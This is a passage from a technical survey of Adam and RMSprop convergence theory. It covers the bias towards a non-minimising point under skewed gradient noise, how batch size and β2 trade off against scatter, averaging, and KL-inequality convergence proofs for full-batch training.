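The problem here does not depend on β1 and β2, unlike the counterexamples of Reddi and colleagues. With the asymmetric data fixed, for any β2 below 1 there is at least one batch size at which Adam misses the minimiser. This is consistent with the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which for such data guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the critical points.

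The negative half of the theorem rules out only the claim that, on asymmetric data, Adam converges to the minimiser for every batch size M. The proof shows that convergence fails for M = 1, which is enough to refute that claim but does not establish failure at, say, M = 32.

In the sign-following example, θ drifts to the median of the batch average. That median is 0 for batch sizes M = 1, 2 and 3, and 0.25 for M = 4. For M = 5 it is 0.2, which is exactly the minimiser even though the data are asymmetric. Failure at one batch size therefore does not imply failure at another, although the theorem still does not cover the M = 5 case.

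### Why symmetry cancels the error

At the minimiser of this quadratic loss, symmetric data make the gradients g and −g equally likely. Reversing the sign of every gradient in a history leaves the second moment v unchanged, because v contains only squares, but it changes the sign of m and therefore of the update. The original and reversed histories are equally likely, so their updates cancel on average and the field is zero at the minimiser. This holds for every batch size because an average of independent symmetric draws is also symmetric.

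This alone would not show that Adam returns to the minimiser after moving away. For that, Dereich and colleagues look at one gradient at a time. Write c for what all the other gradients contribute to v, and κ for the weight of the chosen one. If its value is x, its contribution to the ratio is proportional to

x / (ε + √(c + κx²)).

This function increases with x, since the numerator grows faster than the denominator. Moving θ above the minimiser shifts every possible gradient upwards, which raises the average contribution from zero to a positive number. Adam subtracts this contribution, so θ moves back down. Below the minimiser, the average contribution is negative, so θ moves up. This holds for each gradient in the history, whatever the others are, so the field always points towards the minimiser.

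For asymmetric data, the table above shows the main step of the proof. At the minimiser, with all other gradients held fixed, the larger of the two possible gradients has the larger denominator, so the average contribution is not zero. All the contributions have the same sign, so the field is not zero, and Adam cannot converge to the minimiser.

The argument depends on whether the gradient noise is symmetric at the minimiser. For the loss ‖θ − x‖², the gradient is 2(θ − x), so the noise is symmetric exactly when the data are. For other losses, symmetric data can produce asymmetric gradients. This would probably cause an offset too, but the theorem does not cover those losses.

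Dereich and colleagues also ran simulations with two-valued data and with skew normal data, whose distribution is a bell curve with one tail longer than the other. The theorem does not cover the skew normal case. They report that the simulations illustrate the predicted failure to reach the minimiser, and suggest that their bounds on the offset, which shrink in proportion to 1/M and to 1 − β2, have the best possible order.

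The negative half of the theorem shows only that Adam does not converge to the minimiser, so proving that it converges somewhere else takes a separate result. For the same quadratic loss with any bounded data, Dereich and Jentzen prove that Adam converges to a single point with probability 1 if the batch size is large enough, but they do not say how large it must be.

### Learning rates that do not vanish

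All these limit theorems assume that the learning rate tends to zero. In practice it usually stops at a positive value. Dereich and colleagues list training settings in which the learning rate falls from 6 · 10⁻⁵ to 6 · 10⁻⁶ for GPT-3 and from 2.2 · 10⁻⁴ to 7.3 · 10⁻⁶ for DeepSeek-V3.

If the learning rate does not tend to zero and the batch size is fixed, the parameters generally do not converge to any point. Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2024) prove this in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* for Adam on the loss ‖θ − x‖², where the data x are bounded and not constant. They show that if γ_n²/M_n does not tend to zero, where γ_n is the learning rate and M_n the batch size at step n, then the mean squared distance between θ_n and any candidate limit, even a random one, does not tend to zero either. The result holds for every β1 and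 β2 in [0, 1) and also for SGD, so Adam's denominator does not cause the failure to converge.

θ_n can converge in mean square only if the mean square of the steps θ_n − θ_{n−1} tends to zero. But every step contains new noise from the latest batch, with a variance of order γ_n²/M_n, where γ_n is the learning rate and M_n is the batch size. This variance does not tend to zero if both are constant, but it does if the batches grow without limit, even at a constant learning rate.

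A December 2026 version of the paper extends the result to deep networks with squared-error loss and bounded data. The activation function must be continuously differentiable, which excludes max(0, x), and the lowest possible expected loss must be positive. Without the second condition, the noise could die out as the network came to fit the data perfectly.

For SGD on the running example, one can calculate how far the parameters scatter. With a constant learning rate γ < 1, θ eventually fluctuates around 0.2 with variance

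0.16γ / (M(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.001 and M = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.013. It shrinks like √γ, which matches the √γ_n in the bounds above. Adam's parameters scatter similarly, but around a zero of its vector field instead of the minimiser.

### What averaging removes

Averaging the parameters over the run is a standard way to reduce scatter. For SGD, this technique, called Polyak–Ruppert averaging, gives an error of order n^(−1/2) after n steps, whereas the error of the last step shrinks more slowly. Dereich and Jentzen (2026) prove the corresponding result for Adam with fixed β1 and β2 in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer*.

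Let θ* be a zero of the Adam vector field, and let θ̄_n be the average of the parameters over the first n steps, possibly leaving out a fixed number at the start. Near θ*, the field must be approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is a matrix whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so that the field pulls the parameters back. Among the runs that converge to θ*, the distribution of

√n · (θ̄_n − θ*)

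then approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹Γ(H⁻¹)ᵀ. The matrix Γ measures the noise. Each gradient stays in the running averages and affects many later updates, so Γ is the covariance of a gradient's total effect on the current and all later updates. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this noise into a displacement of the parameters.

If the field is smooth enough, learning rates γ_n = n^(−ν) with 1/2 < ν < 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions. The error after the last step is then of order n^(−ν/2). For ν = 0.6 and a million steps, this is about 0.016, compared with 0.001 for the average, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires each entry of the gradient to exceed some fixed size with probability greater than 1 − β2, which keeps the denominator away from zero. This requirement excludes a network that fits every example exactly at θ*.

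The average converges to θ*, so averaging removes the scatter but not the offset. In the running example, averaged SGD has a standard deviation of about 0.4/√n around the minimiser, or 0.0004 after a million steps. If Adam's average has a similar spread, any offset much larger than that dominates its error, and a longer run barely reduces the error.

Letting β1 and β2 approach 1 during the run can remove the offset. An and Huo (2026), in *A Polyak–Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum*, study this approach on strongly convex losses. They make 1 − β2 proportional to 1/n, where n is the step number, and let 1 − β1 shrink more slowly. The second-moment estimate then averages squared gradients over a fixed fraction of the run so far. Under further assumptions on the run, they prove that the averaged parameters are centred on the true minimiser and have the same limiting covariance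 as averaged SGD.

An and Huo left open whether Adam with constant β1 and β2 could reach the same limit. The theorem for fixed β1 and β2 shows that it cannot when the zero of the field differs from the minimiser and the run converges to that zero. The average then stays a fixed distance from the minimiser, and √n times that distance grows without bound.

Averaging over the whole run is also less useful for neural networks than the theorem might suggest. Dereich and Jentzen cite their earlier simulations, in which it reduced the error on strongly convex problems but not when training deep networks. Their explanation is that a network's parameters often seem to drift towards infinity, in which case an average over all steps lags behind. Averaging only the last 1,000 steps, or giving recent steps more weight, often did better than plain Adam.

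## How close to a minimiser do the final parameters end, and what do larger batches buy?

When the gradients are noisy, two things keep Adam away from a minimiser: the offset, which further training does not remove, and scatter, which shrinks with the learning rate. For strongly convex losses, Dereich and colleagues bound both in the paper that contains the symmetry theorem. Let D_n be the typical distance between θ_n and the minimiser θ*. More exactly, D_n is the p-th root of the mean of ‖θ_n − θ*‖^p for some large p, which is never smaller than the mean distance. Then

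D_n ≤ c_0 · (1 − β2)/M + c_β · √γ_n if M ≥ c_0,

D_n ≤ c_0/M + c_β · √γ_n if M < c_0.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The loss is twice continuously differentiable, its average over the data is strongly convex, and the data are bounded independent draws.
- ε is positive and fixed, β1² < β2, and β2 stays above some fixed positive number.
- The learning rate tends to zero under the same conditions as in the symmetry theorem.
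- The parameters stay in one bounded region in every run.

SGD satisfies the same bound without the first term.

The theorem gives no values for c_0 and c_β. Neither depends on M or n, but both may depend on the loss, the data, ε and the learning-rate schedule, and c_β may also depend on β1 and β2. Moving β2 towards 1 shrinks the first term, but the theorem does not show how much this enlarges the second.

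Because c_0 is also the threshold for M, the first term is above 1 when M is below c_0. For very small batches, the bound follows from the assumption that the parameters stay bounded, since a large enough c_0 makes it true whatever Adam does. Dereich and Jentzen had proved a similar bound for the loss ‖θ − x‖² and large batches in 2024. It puts Adam's limit within a constant times 1/M of the minimiser, but lacks the factor 1 − β2.

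### The size of the offset

A heuristic expansion, which is not part of the proof, explains the first term and gives a rough estimate of its size. It assumes a single parameter, β1 = 0 and a negligible ε. Let h be the curvature of F at the minimiser, σ² the variance of the single-example gradients there, and μ3 their third central moment (the mean cubed deviation from their average). The gradient g of a batch of M examples then has variance s² = σ²/M and third central moment μ3/M².

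Suppose that earlier gradients have brought the second moment v to its typical value s². The latest gradient changes it to s² + (1 − β2)(g² − s²), so for β2 close to 1

1/√v ≈ 1/s − (1 − β2)(g² − s²)/(2s³).

If the parameter is x above the minimiser, g has mean hx. Multiplying by g, averaging, and dropping smaller terms gives

E[g/√v] ≈ hx/s − (1 − β2)μ3/(2s³M²).

Adam settles where this average is zero, which is at

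x ≈ (1 − β2) · μ3 / (2hσ²M).

The offset depends on the product of the noise's size and its skewness. Both fall in proportion to 1/√M as the batch grows, which gives the factor 1/M. The skewness falls because the distribution of an average of many draws approaches a symmetric bell curve.

In the running example, the data are 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (θ − X)². At the minimiser, 0.2, the gradient is −1.6 or 0.4, so h = 2, σ² = 0.64 and μ3 = −0.768. The offset is about −0.3(1 − β2)/M. For β2 = 0.95, this is −0.015 with a batch size of 1 and about −0.0005 with a batch size of 32. The expansion is unreliable far from β2 = 1. At β2 = 0 and M = 1, it gives an offset of −0.3, but the sign-following calculation above gave −0.2.

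Momentum makes the offset somewhat smaller. A gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − β1)β1^k in the numerator and (1 − β2)β2^k in v, so it adds an error in proportion to the product of these weights. Summing over k multiplies the offset by

(1 − β1)/(1 − β1β2).

The proof by Dereich and colleagues contains the same factor. For β1 = 0.9, the factor is 0.99 at β2 = 0.999 and 0.69 at β2 = 0.95.

### Offset against scatter

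Larger batches also reduce the scatter, but by less than one might expect. Near the minimiser, Adam's denominator is about σ/√M, so Adam behaves roughly like SGD with a learning rate of γ√M/σ. A larger batch makes the gradients less noisy and at the same time raises this effective learning rate. For a small constant γ, the variance of the parameter is then about

γσ/(2h√M),

compared with γσ²/(2hM) for SGD. Doubling the batch reduces the standard deviation by 29% for SGD and only by 16% for Adam. The higher effective learning rate does have a benefit, which is that Adam returns to the minimiser faster after a disturbance.

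In the running example, Adam's variance is 0.2γ/√M. The table shows the learning rate at which the standard deviation equals the offset, again for β1 = 0. At higher learning rates, the standard deviation is larger.

| β2 | M | Offset | Learning rate at which scatter equals the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | −0.015 | 0.0011 |
| 0.95 | 32 | −0.00047 | 6 · 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.999 | 1 | −0.0003 | 4.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
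| 0.999 | 32 | −0.000009 | 2.5 · 10⁻⁹ |

Dereich and colleagues make a similar comparison with the two terms of their bound. For M = 32 and β2 = 0.95,

(1 − β2)/M = 1/640 = √(1/409,600),

so the first term matters only once γ_n is below about 1/409,600, or 2.4 · 10⁻⁶. Most of the final learning rates in their list of language models are higher than this, though one is 8 · 10⁻⁷. Language models also use much larger batches. With M = 2,048, the same calculation gives 6 · 10⁻¹⁰.

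This comparison assumes that c_0 and c_β are equal, which the theorem does not establish. If c_0 were ten times c_β, the first term would matter below 1/4,096. No language model has a strongly convex loss, so the figures can only suggest that Adam's offset is a minor source of error when training one.

If the number of examples is limited, a larger batch means fewer steps. Suppose a run processes N examples in batches of M, so that it takes n = N/M steps, and let γ_n = n^(−r) with r just below 1. The second term of the bound is then about c_β√(M/N), which grows with M, while the first term falls like 1/M. The bound is smallest when M is of order N^(1/3). It is then of order N^(−1/3), compared with N^(−1/2) for SGD with a batch size of 1, so halving Adam's bound takes eight times as many examples. The heuristic for the scatter suggests a slightly better rate of N^(−2/5).

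Raising β2 reduces the offset without requiring more examples. Without momentum, raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 has the same effect on the offset as using a batch 50 times as large. With β1 = 0.9, the equivalent batch is 35 times as large. However, v then takes longer to adapt when the gradients change.

With the full batch, both sources of error disappear. Dereich and colleagues note that the learning rate then does not have to tend to zero. If it is constant and small enough, the distance to the minimiser shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

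### The constants, and a gap in the proof

The heuristic constant for the offset in the running example is 0.3. The proof also gives an explicit constant, but it grows like ε^(−3), which is 10²⁴ at the usual ε = 10⁻⁸. The smallest batch size the proof covers grows like ε^(−6). For one parameter, with the strong-convexity constant and the loss's derivatives all about 1, that minimum is about 10⁵² examples.

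For such batches, ε is much larger than the gradient noise and dominates the denominator near the minimiser. In ordinary training, the noise is usually far larger than ε. The theorem proves that the offset eventually shrinks at least as fast as (1 − β2)/M, but at a batch size of 32 only the expansion and simulations support this formula.

The proof also has a gap when there are several parameters. It claims that the Adam vector field, the average update defined above, always brings the parameters closer to the minimiser once the batch is large enough. To show this, it multiplies the matrix of second derivatives of F by a diagonal matrix that represents Adam's denominators, and treats the product as positive definite because both factors are. That does not follow when the diagonal entries differ. A counterexample is

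F(θ_1, θ_2) = 0.5θ_1² + 0.09θ_1θ_2 + 0.005θ_2²,

which is strongly convex with its minimiser at (0, 0). At the point (1, −5), the gradient is (0.55, 0.04). With exact gradients and a negligible ε, Adam decreases both parameters at the same speed. The first moves towards 0 and the second moves away from it, and the overall distance to the minimiser grows.

The argument works for a single parameter and for losses such as ‖θ − x‖², in which the parameters do not interact. The theorem may well be true in general, but a complete proof needs to measure progress by either the loss, which still falls in the counterexample, or a distance that weights the parameters differently, which should shrink near a minimiser.

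### Proving that the parameters stay bounded

The assumption that the parameters stay bounded matters because Adam's short steps can add up to an infinite distance. Each step is at most a few times the learning rate γ_n, but the learning rates have an infinite sum. On a strongly convex loss, SGD's average step towards the minimiser grows with the distance from it, which helps to keep the parameters bounded. Adam's normalisation removes most of that growth, so its average step far from the minimiser is about γ_n, whatever the distance.

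*Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis* (Dereich, Do and Jentzen, 2026) proves that Adam's parameters stay bounded instead of assuming it. Such a result is called an a priori bound because it comes before the convergence proof that uses it. An earlier bound for the loss ‖θ − x‖² grew without limit as β2 approached 1. The new bound is the same for all β1 and β2, as long as β1 stays above some fixed positive number and β2 exceeds β1² by at least that number.

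Two further assumptions are important. The gradient must depend only weakly on the data when θ is large, with its derivative with respect to the data growing at most like ‖θ‖^r for some r < 1/2. The gradient must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the minimiser. Far from the minimiser, the noise is therefore small compared with the gradient, and nearly all batches indicate the same direction towards the minimiser.

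Second, the loss of every data point must be strongly convex, not just the average loss. This is probably because the bound holds for every possible sequence of data. Suppose that an example has the loss 2x² or −x² with equal probability. The average loss, x²/2, is strongly convex. But the second loss pushes x away from 0 at every distance, and with a batch size of 1, the first N draws all have this loss with probability 2^(−N). Then x moves outwards by roughly γ_1 + … + γ_N, which exceeds any fixed bound if N is large enough. Adam might still stay bounded in most runs, or converge in all but a negligible share of them, but the convergence theorem assumes a single bound for all runs, and here there is none.

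This requirement excludes ordinary linear regression with random inputs and more than one parameter. The loss of one example, (⟨a, θ⟩ − y)², does not change when θ moves at right angles to the input a, so it is not strongly convex. The theorem covers losses of the form ‖Aθ − f(x)‖² with a fixed invertible matrix A and a continuous function f, because every example then has the same curvature. It also covers these losses with certain regularisation terms added, such as √(‖Bθ‖² + 1) for a matrix B.

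With boundedness proved, Dereich and colleagues obtain the same two-term bound as before without assuming anything about the run. They describe it as the first unconditional bound of this kind for Adam, even for quadratic losses. The result relies on the convergence analysis in the symmetry paper, so it seems to have the gap described above for losses with interacting parameters.

### A loss bound for RMSprop

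One way to avoid the problem of growing distances is to follow the loss instead. *Convergence rates for the RMSprop optimizer with full control of the hyperparameters* (Dereich and Jentzen, August 2026) does this for RMSprop with bias correction, which is Adam with β1 = 0. Its theorem also allows nonconvex losses.

The theorem concerns a region V of parameter space. In V, the loss must satisfy a local PL inequality, which means that the excess loss is at most a constant P times ‖∇F‖². F must also be smooth with constant L, and no entry of a mini-batch gradient may exceed a fixed size G in V. Let E_n be the expected excess loss after n steps, where runs that have already left V count as zero, and let E_0 be the excess loss at the start. Then for every n

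E_n ≤ e^(−η(γ_2 + … + γ_n)) · (√E_0 + γ_1√(Ld/2))² + C_0γ_n + C_1(1 − β2)²,

with η = 1/(2P(G + 1)) and d the number of parameters.

The first term is what remains of the initial loss, and it decays exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. The second comes from gradient noise and also occurs in SGD. The third comes from the offset and contains the square of 1 − β2 because the excess loss near a minimum grows with the square of the distance from it. With a constant learning rate, the first term still vanishes and the other two remain.

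The new result is that C_0 and C_1 do not depend on β2 or ε, and the theorem even allows ε = 0. Proofs that must allow for steps of γ/ε times the gradient, like several of those above, can contain a factor of ε^(−2) because the descent inequality squares the step. As Dereich and Jentzen point out, this factor would be 10¹⁶ at the default ε = 10⁻⁸, making the bound useless in practice.

They instead prove that the second moment v is rarely small. This requires that no gradient entry vanishes too often. Formally, there must be positive numbers a and b such that, for every θ in V, every entry g_i of the mini-batch gradient and every λ ≥ 0,

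E[exp(−λg_i²)] ≤ exp(−min{aλ, b}).

Letting λ grow shows that g_i can be exactly zero with probability at most e^(−b). The theorem also requires e^(−b) < β2³ because the main step of the proof bounds the mean of 1/v³. Each time a gradient entry is zero, v is multiplied by about β2, so 1/v³ is multiplied by about β2^(−3). If zero entries occur with probability above β2³, the mean can grow without limit.

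At β2 = 0.95, every gradient entry must therefore be nonzero in more than 14% of batches, and at β2 = 0.999 in more than 0.3%. The parameters for a rare word in a language model may well violate even the 0.3% condition. A network that fits all its training examples exactly violates both conditions, because every mini-batch gradient is then zero.

The bound on 1/v³ controls the error caused by v containing the current gradient. The mean of g/√v equals the product of the means of g and 1/√v, plus a covariance. The product lowers the loss. Once v has had time to build up, the covariance is at most of order 1 − β2, because that is the current gradient's weight in v. A standard inequality splits the covariance's effect on the loss into a part absorbed by the decrease from the product and a part of order (1 − β2)².

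At the start of a run, v can be zero or tiny, and the mean of 1/v³ may be infinite. For each parameter, the proof therefore handles the steps before v first exceeds a fixed level separately. The probability that v has not exceeded that level after n steps falls exponentially with n, and until it does, bias correction limits the step to γ_n√n. The bound therefore holds from the first step.

Although C_1 does not depend on ε, it can be very large. If V is the interval from 0 to 1 in the running example and β2 = 0.999, the condition on the gradients holds with a = 0.32 and b = 0.2, and the formula in the proof gives a C_1 of about 3 · 10¹¹. The third term of the bound is then about 300,000, but the excess loss in this interval never exceeds 0.64. The heuristic offset of −0.0003 corresponds to an excess loss of about 10⁻⁷. The third term falls below 0.64 only if 1 − β2 is smaller than about 1.5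 · 10⁻⁶.

The theorem also shows no benefit from larger batches. Squaring the first term of the Adam bound suggests an excess loss of order (1 − β2)²/M², but C_1 contains no factor of 1/M². C_1 is proportional to a^(−3), and a has to shrink as batches grow because the gradient near a minimum becomes smaller. In one of Dereich and Jentzen's examples, a falls like 1/M², so C_1 grows like M⁶. This growth comes from the method of proof, since averaging over more examples does not make RMSprop worse in this way.

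### What this gives for nonconvex losses

The local PL inequality can hold on an interval where the loss is not convex. For the double well F(x) = (x² − 1)², the excess loss is (x² − 1)² and the squared gradient is 16x²(x² − 1)², so their ratio is 1/(16x²). The inequality therefore holds with P = 6.25 on the interval from 0.1 to 1.5, even though the graph of F curves downwards between 0.1 and about 0.58. The P required grows without limit as the left end of the interval approaches the local maximum at 0.

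The double well fails the smoothness condition far from the origin, but the theorem still applies because it lets one replace F outside V with any suitable smooth, nonnegative function. For the same reason, the theorem applies to a valley whose lowest point is not the global minimum. The bound then limits the loss relative to the bottom of that valley, but doesn't show whether the loss is lower elsewhere in parameter space.

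Dereich and Jentzen also treat linear and nonlinear regression. For linear least squares with a fixed matrix and random targets, the minimisers may form a line or a plane, and the theorem bounds the loss but doesn't determine which minimiser the parameters approach. For nonlinear regression, they verify the condition on the gradients if the targets have a bounded probability density and the model's output depends on every parameter throughout V. A neural network violates the second requirement wherever all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, because the unit's incoming weights then have no effect on the output. V must exclude such points, and the PL inequality is a separate requirement.

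A bound on the parameter error is also possible without convexity, but its assumptions are harder to check. The convergence analysis of Dereich and colleagues contains a local result for Adam with fixed β1 and β2. Let f be the Adam vector field, and let z be a zero of f in a bounded region V. Suppose that for some κ > 0 and every θ in V

⟨f(θ), θ − z⟩ ≤ −κ‖θ − z‖²,

so that the average update always points at least partly towards z. If the learning rate tends to zero slowly enough and the parameters stay in V with probability 1, the typical distance from θ_n to z is at most a constant times √γ_n for all large n. Nothing in this result requires F to be convex, and the gap described above does not affect it, since it assumes the inequality that the other proof fails to establish.

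The target is z, not a minimiser of F. If V contains a minimiser with positive curvature in every direction, the expansion above suggests z lies within order (1 − β2)/M of it. However, the paper proves its bound on this distance only for losses that are strongly convex everywhere.

Staying in V with probability 1 is also a severe condition. If at every point between the valley and the edge of V some batches push the parameters outwards, then a long enough sequence of such batches can always carry the parameters out, because the learning rates have an infinite sum. Such a sequence has a small but positive probability. The 2024 theorem of Dereich and Jentzen is more useful here because it bounds the distance only for as long as the run stays in the region.

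Runs that leave V also contribute nothing to E_n in the RMSprop theorem, so E_n can be small even if most runs leave. If 90% leave, the average excess loss of the remaining 10% can be ten times the bound on E_n. Dereich and Jentzen refer to a priori bounds as a way to rule out exits, but the uniform bounds for Adam described above require every example's loss to be strongly convex. For a nonconvex loss, one still needs a separate argument that a run reaches a suitable region and is likely to stay there.

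## Do the parameters converge to one point on a neural network's loss?

Because a nonconvex loss can have many minimisers, it is easier to show that the parameters converge to some point than to bound their distance to a minimiser chosen in advance. With mini-batches, Adam can converge only to a zero of its vector field, which is usually not a critical point of the loss. The main theorem below avoids this problem by assuming full-batch training.

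### Wandering along a valley

Even when exact gradients tend to zero, the parameters need not settle. The minimisers of a network's loss often form a curve or a surface. A tiny example is a linear network with two weights, a and b, that should reproduce its input. On the input 1, its loss is

F(a, b) = (ab − 1)²,

which is zero along the whole curve ab = 1.

Near such a valley the gradient is small, so gradient descent takes small steps, but these can still add up to an infinite distance. Suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1, and its nth step has length 1/n. It completes its first lap after about 300 steps, and each further lap takes about 535 times as many steps as the one before. The point still keeps circling forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

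On some smooth losses, the parameters never converge to one point, even though the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero. In a standard counterexample, the valley floor is a circle, and a shallow groove spirals down towards it, winding around infinitely many times. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent follows the groove and keeps circling.

### An inequality that excludes endless grooves

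The groove works only because the loss is extremely flat near the valley floor. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) inequality rules out such flatness. It requires that for every point θ̄ there are constants c > 0 and 0 < α < 1 such that, for all θ close enough to θ̄,

|F(θ) − F(θ̄)|^α ≤ c · ‖∇F(θ)‖.

The inequality matters only near critical points, since elsewhere the gradient stays away from zero. At a minimum, α = 1/2 gives a local version of the PL inequality. The function x⁴ needs α = 3/4 at zero, because (x⁴)^(3/4) = |x|³ is a quarter of the slope's size. A loss that rises like e^(−1/s) at distance s from the valley floor violates the inequality for every α. With α = 0.9, the left side is about 2 times the slope at s = 0.01 and about 12,000 times at s = 0.005. This ratio grows without bound as s approaches zero, so no constant c is large enough.

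Łojasiewicz proved that every analytic function satisfies the inequality. If a network's activation function and error measure are both analytic, the training loss is analytic too, so the inequality holds for any data and any number of layers. However, this argument gives no values for c and α, which can differ between critical points.

### The path length of gradient descent

For gradient descent, the inequality limits the total distance that the parameters can travel. Let u_n be the height of the loss at step n above the value it converges to. If γ_n ≤ 1/L, the descent inequality gives

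u_{n−1} − u_n ≥ (γ_n/2)‖∇F(θ_{n−1})‖² = ½ · ‖∇F(θ_{n−1})‖ · ‖θ_n − θ_{n−1}‖.

So a long step has to lower the loss considerably, unless the gradient is small. By the KL inequality, the gradient is at least u_{n−1}^α/c, and therefore

‖θ_n − θ_{n−1}‖ ≤ 2c · (u_{n−1} − u_n)/u_{n−1}^α ≤ (2c/(1 − α)) · (u_{n−1}^(1−α) − u_n^(1−α)).

The last expression is a difference between successive values of one quantity. Summing over all steps after step k leaves a total length of at most

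(2c/(1 − α)) · u_k^(1−α).

A path of finite length has to end at a point, so the parameters converge.

In the two-weight network, the inequality holds with α = 1/2 and c = 1/2 wherever ab ≥ 1/2, which limits the total distance traveled to 2√u_k. So a run that starts near the curve with a loss of 0.01 can travel at most 0.2 in total, even though the valley is infinitely long.

For a general loss, the constants c and α apply only near one point, so the proof also has to show that the parameters stay near that point. If the parameters stay bounded, they come arbitrarily close to at least one point θ̄ infinitely often. Eventually they are close to θ̄ at a step when u_k is so small that the remaining path is too short to leave the region where the inequality holds.

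### What momentum and the denominator add

Ibragimov and Jentzen extend this argument to Adam. The denominator is the easier part to handle. If the parameters stay bounded, every gradient entry stays below some size G, and so does √v̂_n. Adam then multiplies each entry of the momentum by a number between 1/(G + ε) and 1/ε. A gradient step rescaled by such numbers still points in a direction in which the loss falls, and its length is still at most a constant times the gradient norm. The argument therefore holds however the denominator changes from step to step within these limits. Used directly, though, the limits lengthen the bound on the path by a factor of about G/ε, which is 10⁸ for G = 1 and the usual ε.

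Momentum is harder to handle because it can carry the parameters uphill. Since old gradients fade exponentially and the parameters move by at most a constant times γ_n per step, the corrected momentum differs from the current gradient by an error of order γ_n. Late in the run, this gives

F(θ_n) ≤ F(θ_{n−1}) − c_1γ_n‖∇F(θ_{n−1})‖² + c_2γ_n³

for some positive constants c_1 and c_2. The loss may rise, but only by c_2γ_n³. The proof therefore adds to u_n a reserve equal to all the increases still possible, c_2(γ_{n+1}³ + γ_{n+2}³ + …). The sum of height and reserve never increases.

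With γ_n = n^(−ν), the reserve is of order n^(1−3ν), and the proof distinguishes two kinds of step:

- If the gradient norm is larger than about n^(1/2−ν), the decrease in the loss outweighs the reserve, and the KL argument limits the step as before.
- If the gradient norm is smaller, the step is at most of order n^(−ν) · n^(1/2−ν) = n^(1/2−2ν). Such steps have a finite total length if 2ν − 1/2 > 1, which means ν > 3/4.

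The theorem restricts the learning rate to control this error, and the restriction may reflect the proof more than Adam itself. Gradient descent without momentum doesn't have this error.

### The theorem for full-batch Adam

The result, from July 2026, applies to fully connected networks with an analytic activation function. Examples are softplus, ln(1 + e^x), and GELU, a smooth relative of max(0, x). Suppose that Adam uses both bias corrections, any fixed β1 and β2 in [0, 1), any ε > 0 and full-batch gradients. Suppose also that γ_n stays between two positive multiples of n^(−ν), with 3/4 < ν ≤ 1. Then every bounded run converges to a critical point θ* of the loss, and there is a constant C > 0 such that for every n

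|F(θ_n) − F(θ*)| + ‖θ_n − θ*‖^C ≤ C / (1 + 2^(−ν) + … + n^(−ν)).

Unlike many of the theorems above, this one does not require β1² < β2. It covers squared error and other analytic losses, including those with a penalty on large weights. The same proof works for RMSprop, AMSGrad and several other optimisers.

Boundedness is the hardest assumption to check. Some losses have no critical point to converge to. The loss ln(1 + e^(−θ)), the usual classification loss for one example and a single weight θ, has a slope that is never zero, so the theorem implies that no run with these learning rates stays bounded. The same can happen to any classifier that separates its training data perfectly, because scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss.

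The assumption of exact gradients is also essential. The general theorem tolerates errors in the momentum's gradients if they shrink at least as fast as n^(−ν), but mini-batch noise at a fixed batch size usually doesn't shrink. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that use max(0, x), because this function is not analytic, or runs with a constant learning rate or with γ_n proportional to 1/√n.

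The limit may be a saddle or a poor minimum. For example, if a GELU network starts with all weights and biases at zero, every partial derivative except the one for the output layer's bias is zero throughout the run, because GELU(0) = 0. With squared error, Adam converges to a network that predicts the average target for every input. This run meets every condition of the theorem, although such a start is as exceptional as one exactly on the hump of the double well.

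### What the rate amounts to

The guaranteed rate is very slow. At ν = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about 14.4 after a million steps, so the bound on the loss difference has fallen to about 1/14 of an unknown constant. Halving that bound takes nearly two trillion steps. A smaller ν makes the bound on the loss shrink faster, but the proof's bound on the distance contains a second term, of order n^(3/2−2ν), which then shrinks more slowly.

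| ν | Factor in the loss bound after a million steps | Total steps for half that factor | Second distance term after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/14 | 1.8 trillion | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1/30 | 290 million | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 1/75 | 28 million | 0.25 |
| 0.76 | 1/111 | 17 million | 0.76 |

Even the exponent in the bound on the distance is unknown. If C were 10, the factor of 1/14 would become 14^(−1/10), or about 0.77, so a million steps would reduce the bound by only 23%.

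Convergence may be much faster than the proof guarantees. To cover every α below 1, the proof uses only the weak bound that u_n falls by at least a multiple of γ_n · u_{n−1}² per step, apart from the momentum error. This makes 1/u_n grow in proportion to the sum of the learning rates. If α = 1/2, as at the valley of the two-weight network, u_n instead falls by a multiple of γ_n · u_{n−1} per step, so it shrinks exponentially in that sum until the momentum error dominates.

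The learning-rate schedule can also limit how far the parameters move. With γ_n = 0.001/n, the learning rates of the first million steps add up to only 0.014, so for typical gradients a parameter can hardly move further than that. The theorem also allows schedules such as 10/(10,000 + n), which start near 0.001 and fall much later.

### Averages tied to the learning rate

An earlier paper, *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Barakat and Bianchi, 2018), used the KL inequality for Adam and allowed noisy gradients, but it changed β1 and β2 together with the learning rate γ, setting 1 − β1 = r1γ and 1 − β2 = r2γ. Kingma and Ba's settings correspond to r1 = 100 and r2 = 1, so halving γ would mean raising β1 to 0.95 and β2 to 0.9995.

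As γ tends to zero, Adam follows a system of differential equations. Apart from bias correction, these are

dθ/dt = −m/(√v + ε), dm/dt = r1 · (∇F(θ) − m), dv/dt = r2 · (S(θ) − v),

where S(θ) is the expected squared mini-batch gradient, entry by entry. The loss can rise along a solution, as a rolling ball can climb a slope. The proof therefore adds a term that resembles kinetic energy and follows

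F(θ) + Σ m_i² / (2r1(√v_i + ε)).

Friction in the momentum equation lowers this total. A falling v can raise it, because v is in the denominator, but friction outweighs this effect if r2 ≤ 4r1. If the loss also satisfies the KL inequality, every solution that starts with m = v = 0 converges to a single critical point. The distance to that point shrinks exponentially in t for α = 1/2 and otherwise at least as fast as t^(−(1−α)/(2α−1)), up to a constant. This bound is t^(−1/2) for α = 3/4 but only t^(−1/8) for α = 0.9.

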